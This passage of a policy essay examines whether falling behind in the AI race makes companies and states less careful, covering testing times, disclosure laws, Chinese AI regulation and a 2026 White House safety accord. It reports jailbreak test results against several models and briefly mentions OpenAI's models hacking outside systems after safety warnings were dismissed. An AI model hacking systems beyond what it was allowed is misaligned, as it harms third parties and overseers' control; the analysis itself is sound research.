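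The choice of indicator also matters. According to the Future of Life Institute, the four companies that weakened their promises to pause also published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and so did xAI. The industry was becoming less cautious in its promises but more cautious in its frameworks, so an analyst can't use one company's promises to correct for the industry-wide trend in another company's framework.

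Nobody can run this comparison on testing times yet. It needs four figures that measure the same thing, and the public doesn't have them.

### The launches nobody investigated

Even a good method fails if the cases are a biased sample. Suppose that leaders and trailing companies each make 40 launches and rush 10 of them. If reporters learn about 6 of the trailing companies' rushed launches and 2 of the leaders', the trailing companies will look three times as careless. Reporters may find more of the trailing companies' rushed launches because people ask what went wrong when a launch fails, but are less curious about a model that gets only a week of testing and works well. Analysts also remember Bard and Llama 4 more easily than Amazon's long wait to release Alexa+.

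Much of the evidence comes from unhappy employees, competitors and litigants. They may all be right, but people in their position seldom report careful launches. The lack of leaks about safety testing for Llama 4 is also weak evidence that the testing went well, since the Future of Life Institute criticizes Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

The bias can also work against the claim. OpenAI is the most famous AI company, and its staff leaked details of rushed tests when it was at or near the front. Researchers could reduce the bias by listing every release above a set level of capability before looking into any of them, then collecting the same facts about each. They could also hide the companies' names from the people who judge how careful the releases were.

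### Records and disclosure laws

The most useful records would be test logs with start and end dates for each model version, minutes of launch reviews that show who asked for a delay, and monthly figures for safety staff. Managers' original launch dates would also help show whether a company cut its testing to save time or finished early.

Three state laws will produce some new information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws requires developers to publish dated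 test logs, staff counts or minutes of launch reviews.

The laws may make the documentation lag a less useful indicator. If every large developer has to publish a report at launch, the lag will be close to zero for careful and careless companies alike. Violations would stand out more, but they would be rare. Incident reports will have dates, though companies with more users will probably file more of them.

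Testing times might become public indirectly. If Meta's promise to report them counts as part of its safety framework, California's law bars the company from dropping it without changing the framework. Illinois auditors could also examine internal logs, and the state could ask the auditors to report when testing began and ended. But these records would all date from 2026 onward, so researchers will still depend on court cases and leaks for the launches of Bard, Llama 4 and Grok 4.

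The federal government may have better data than any state. Its testing center in the Commerce Department has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and with Google DeepMind and xAI since May 2026, so it should know when it received each model it tested and how long it had to test the model before launch. Publishing those dates would reveal little about how the models work. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Such supervision might make it hard for the center to publish dates that embarrass a company or the administration.

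## Whether company behavior predicts what a trailing state would do

The argument from American companies to China works only if four things are true. Falling behind must have made the companies less careful, and a government that is behind must react roughly as a company does. Chip controls must leave China further behind than it would otherwise be. The extra distance must then make China more willing to take risks, although it might instead convince Chinese leaders that hurrying wouldn't help. If each condition independently had a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24 percent. A low figure wouldn't show that the controls are harmless, since China could become reckless for reasons unrelated to how companies behave.

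### Rivalry, uncertainty and reputation

Governments and companies both use competition to justify moving fast. Anthropic cited it when it dropped its commitment to pause, and Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. If states also tend to respond to a rival's carelessness by being careless themselves, as players did in the 2026 race experiment, the leader's carelessness could affect how much risk a trailing state takes more than the size of the lead does.

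States, like companies, can be uncertain about who is ahead, and their uncertainty is probably worse. A company can subscribe to a rival's model and test it within hours of release. A government can do the same with commercial models, but not with those a rival keeps for its army or intelligence services. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, weaker teams choose less safety when each team knows only its own capability. That assumption fits secretive states better than it fits AI companies, so the result may apply more to China than to Meta or xAI.

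Leaders of both companies and states can take losing personally. Former xAI staff described Musk as sensitive about Grok's low app rankings, and Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A leader who expects to be remembered for losing may accept a gamble that is bad for everyone else. But people would also remember a leader who caused a catastrophe, so concern for legacy doesn't always favor haste.

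### Where states differ

A company usually pays for only part of the harm it does. If an accident costs the public $100 billion, a company worth $20 billion would go bankrupt before paying for most of it, so the company has too little reason to prevent such accidents. A government has to deal with all the damage on its own territory. This should make a trailing state more careful than a trailing company, though less so if the harm falls abroad or its leaders don't fear the public. But governments don't always put safety first. In consultations before a 2026 United Nations dialogue on AI, they were the only group that ranked building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

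Courts can make a company pay damages, its customers can leave, and a competitor can buy it. Governments face little of this, which should make a trailing state less careful than a trailing company. The difference may be small, because these pressures on companies can be weak. For example, Grok's downloads rose during the scandal over its sexualized images. More importantly, a company can stop trying to catch up and still survive. Apple, for example, fell behind and decided to build on Google's Gemini. A government can't safely run its army on a rival's model, so it has fewer alternatives to catching up.

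The strongest reason to expect a trailing state to be less careful than a trailing company is that the state may lose its security, while the company would lose money. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions. But the danger depends on what officials believe. A government that thinks its rival's AI could disable its nuclear weapons has a reason to gamble, while one that trusts its deterrent can tolerate being behind. Rendall and colleagues also think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they wouldn't take desperate risks to get it first.

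States can hide more than companies can, which again makes carelessness more likely. Leaks and lawsuits revealed much of what is known about Bard and Grok, but are much less likely to reveal a secret military project. The Soviet Union concealed a major 1957 nuclear accident in the Urals for three decades.

On the other hand, a state can regulate all its developers at once. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, which is the excuse AI companies most often give for not slowing down. A government can remove that excuse by slowing them all, so a trailing state can be more careful than any of its companies could be alone. Governments can also act quickly. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) explains that existing export-control law let the US government stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. But a government can also use its power over developers to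 hurry them.

States can also negotiate with each other, whereas competing companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks about AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Before those talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Being able to negotiate should make a trailing state more careful, because it can ask its rival for restraint in return for its own. It also has some reason to share what it knows about safety and to accept help, since no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about its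 locks against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

The United States and China have so far agreed on little that would affect a release. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States also kept chip controls out of the September talks on incidents. China therefore can't yet offer more careful testing in exchange for chips.

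A trailing state might also attack the leader's data centers or hack its laboratories. Doing so would reduce the trailing state's need to rush its own models, but would hardly make the world safer. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would start a war over AI development that looks harmless, but they think one might risk war if the other seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

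### What Chinese developers test and publish

China's AI developers are the most direct evidence, because they are trailing companies in a trailing state. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models) all release capable open-weight models. They publish some safety work, but less than the leading American companies do.

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, with a paper that mentioned safety training but gave no results from safety benchmarks. It published such results on September 17, in a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*. The documentation lag was 240 days, compared with 87 for GPT-4o and 42 for Grok 4. DeepSeek rated R1 without filters as moderately safe, about level with an early version of GPT-4o, and safer with the filters used in DeepSeek's service. It acknowledged that jailbreaks could get the model to produce plans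 for making explosives and that people who download the model could train away its protections.

Alibaba's July 2024 report on Qwen2 compared how often the model and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. Its May 2025 report on Qwen3 had no comparable section, though Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a free program that screens prompts and answers, that September. Z.ai reported results for GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model can recognize the safe answer but not whether it would help someone make a weapon. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, when it was called Zhipu AI, but more than two years later it had not published a safety framework.

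The Chinese developers Alibaba and Z.ai scored slightly higher than xAI in the Future of Life Institute's index, so developers in a trailing state evidently aren't always less careful than American ones.

DeepSeek looks less safe in outside tests than in its own. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak method to test six models on the same 50 harmful requests.

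| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% |

Being behind explains these results poorly. DeepSeek did worst, but its four-point difference from Meta is only two answers out of 50. Meta had caught up with the leaders with Llama 3.1, and OpenAI made both the best model in the table and the third worst.

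In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much wider difference. With a common jailbreak, an updated R1 complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI isn't neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls. But DeepSeek had released the weights, so anyone could check the result. A more serious limitation is that both tests are over a year old and concern one developer. xAI's scores on F5's test improved greatly in a few months, and DeepSeek's could have improved too.

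### Strict rules, little disclosure

The Chinese state exercises control over AI companies even though disclosure in China is weak. Since August 2023, companies in mainland China have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services. At the time, no American company needed a federal regulator's permission to launch a chatbot.

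A technical standard from 2024 sets out how companies should test a service before they register it:

- They check at least 1,000 of the model's answers to a bank of 2,000 or more questions, and at least 90 percent have to be acceptable. A service can therefore pass with as many as 100 unacceptable answers.
- The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
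- It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it should answer.

Companies submit the results to regulators, who don't publish them. Anthropic's count of the Chinese labs that publish safety results therefore misses this testing.

The tests leave out many dangers. The 31 risks in the standard mainly concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. A model could pass and still help a skilled person develop a biological weapon. The registration rules also exempt models that companies don't offer to the public in mainland China, so they do little about models inside a laboratory or weights that people download abroad. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its files, which helps against deception but not against loss of control.

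American pressure may also have reduced Chinese disclosure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, after earlier announcements had often led to American restrictions. It suggests that chip controls gave owners another reason for secrecy, especially if they used smuggled chips. A wider gap could therefore make Chinese developers look more reckless without changing how they test.

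China's rules became stricter over the same years that the United States tightened its controls. The United States introduced controls in October 2022 and tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024, while China introduced registration in 2023, the testing standard in 2024 and labels in 2025. The recklessness argument implies the opposite pattern. But the Chinese government wants to control political speech whatever its position in AI, and that motive can explain most of these rules.

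China's official statements also sound cautious. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems of early warning and emergency response. A government-backed safety framework published that September lists loss of human control among the dangers. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But such statements are easy to make, and China, as the trailing state, would benefit from any rule that slows the leader.

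China's actions are better evidence. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a license under current American policy. Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for it as China tried to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which the authorities had encouraged it to use. A government desperate to catch up this year would probably buy every chip it could. China seems willing to accept slower progress now in return for independence later, which fits the view of Rendall and colleagues that it isn't obviously racing to superintelligence. They add that it might start if it came to believe the American story that there is a race. This evidence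 is only suggestive, because Bessent has an interest in showing that the controls don't harm Nvidia's sales, and China may be racing in secret.

### The case that a wider gap breeds recklessness

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns about officials who would rather risk losing control of AI than lag behind a rival, and compares this thinking with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If chip controls make China lag further, the warning seems to count against them. Dan Hendrycks advises xAI, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads Meta's AI work.

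They still support the controls. They compare AI chips to the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, whose export many countries restrict together, and credit such restrictions with helping to keep catastrophes rare. They mainly want controls to keep chips from rogue actors, such as terrorists, who wouldn't become more careful if they caught up. They can hold this view and still fear what a desperate state might do. But the controls also affect China, so the benefit of keeping chips from terrorists has to be weighed against any added danger from China.

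The companies' records give the recklessness argument limited support. Google's behavior after ChatGPT shows that an organization with a reputation to protect can lower its standards within weeks of a shock. But Google had just lost its position, while China has been behind throughout. A sudden American breakthrough would put China in a position more like Google's than a slowly widening gap would. Some trailing companies also became more careful, such as Anthropic, which introduced stronger protections against biological misuse in 2025. The records therefore don't support a general rule that each extra month of delay makes a developer more dangerous.

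### The case that a lead buys safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the US could "cash in" part of it and spend the time on safety. In November 2026 Bessent likewise called a continued lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A second version of the argument is that a large gap leaves the other side too far behind to gamble. This fits what Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found, that a trailing state may cut corners when the gap is small but not when it is large.

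That finding doesn't establish how many months count as a large gap. If the threshold were a year, widening the gap from one month to eight could give China the strongest incentive to take risks with safety, while widening it from eight to eighteen could weaken that incentive. Supporters and opponents of chip controls could therefore both be right, but about gaps of different sizes. The companies' behavior provides little evidence of where the threshold is. Meta planned much of its most thorough safety work when it was furthest behind, as this argument predicts, but it had also hired a new team with experience in safety evaluation, which could also explain the work.

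Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. They note that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe. They also object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would accept American terms or submit without a war. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI tend to be short because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, so a country that gives up safety oversight to stay ahead accepts permanent risks for temporary benefits. This is an objection to deregulation more than to chip controls, since a government could restrict chips and still regulate its own companies.

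American companies' behavior supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months when it was well ahead, and tested later models for much less time once rivals were close. But OpenAI's nearest rivals are American. If the United States is a year ahead of China while Anthropic is only a few weeks behind OpenAI, OpenAI can't wait six months without losing its position. A national lead gives companies time for safety work only if something makes all the leading companies slow down together.

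Gan gives a rough idea of what such a rule might achieve. In the paper's main scenario, three racing companies face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during the period in which AI overtakes human scientists. The best common rule that delays the end of that period by no more than 12 months lowers the chance to 47 percent. If a one-year lead over China made that delay acceptable, the lead would allow a 28-percentage-point reduction in risk. Gan took the 75 percent assumption from another group's scenario, so the result is only an illustration. It still shows that a lead can be valuable, but this benefit depends on someone imposing the rule.

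### What the White House accord changes

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could have been such a rule. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it asks each company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

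1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu.

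The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan finds that it wouldn't slow the race. In the model, each company weighs the benefit of arriving a month sooner against how much a month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing company delays another month only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that maximizes the companies' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, which is 33 times smaller. The accord doesn't change what a company gains by being first, so the threshold stays at 0.083.

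Audits could still make development safer by pushing companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, when every company raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies respond by racing faster, raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. The model doesn't account for audit quality, so a very good or very poor audit could have a different effect.

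The accord may matter more for the comparison between American companies. Its terms are the same for Anthropic and OpenAI as for Google, Meta and xAI, so if all of them comply, the trailing companies should become more like the leaders. A board committee might also have helped at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu notes. Auditors could learn who asked for a delay and who refused it, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find.

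The accord changes little about China, because no Chinese developer signed it and it doesn't assure Chinese leaders that American companies will slow down. It does show that a government can bring fierce competitors together in a way that no company could. The Chinese government could do the same with DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and its registration system already gives it more power to enforce any resulting agreement.
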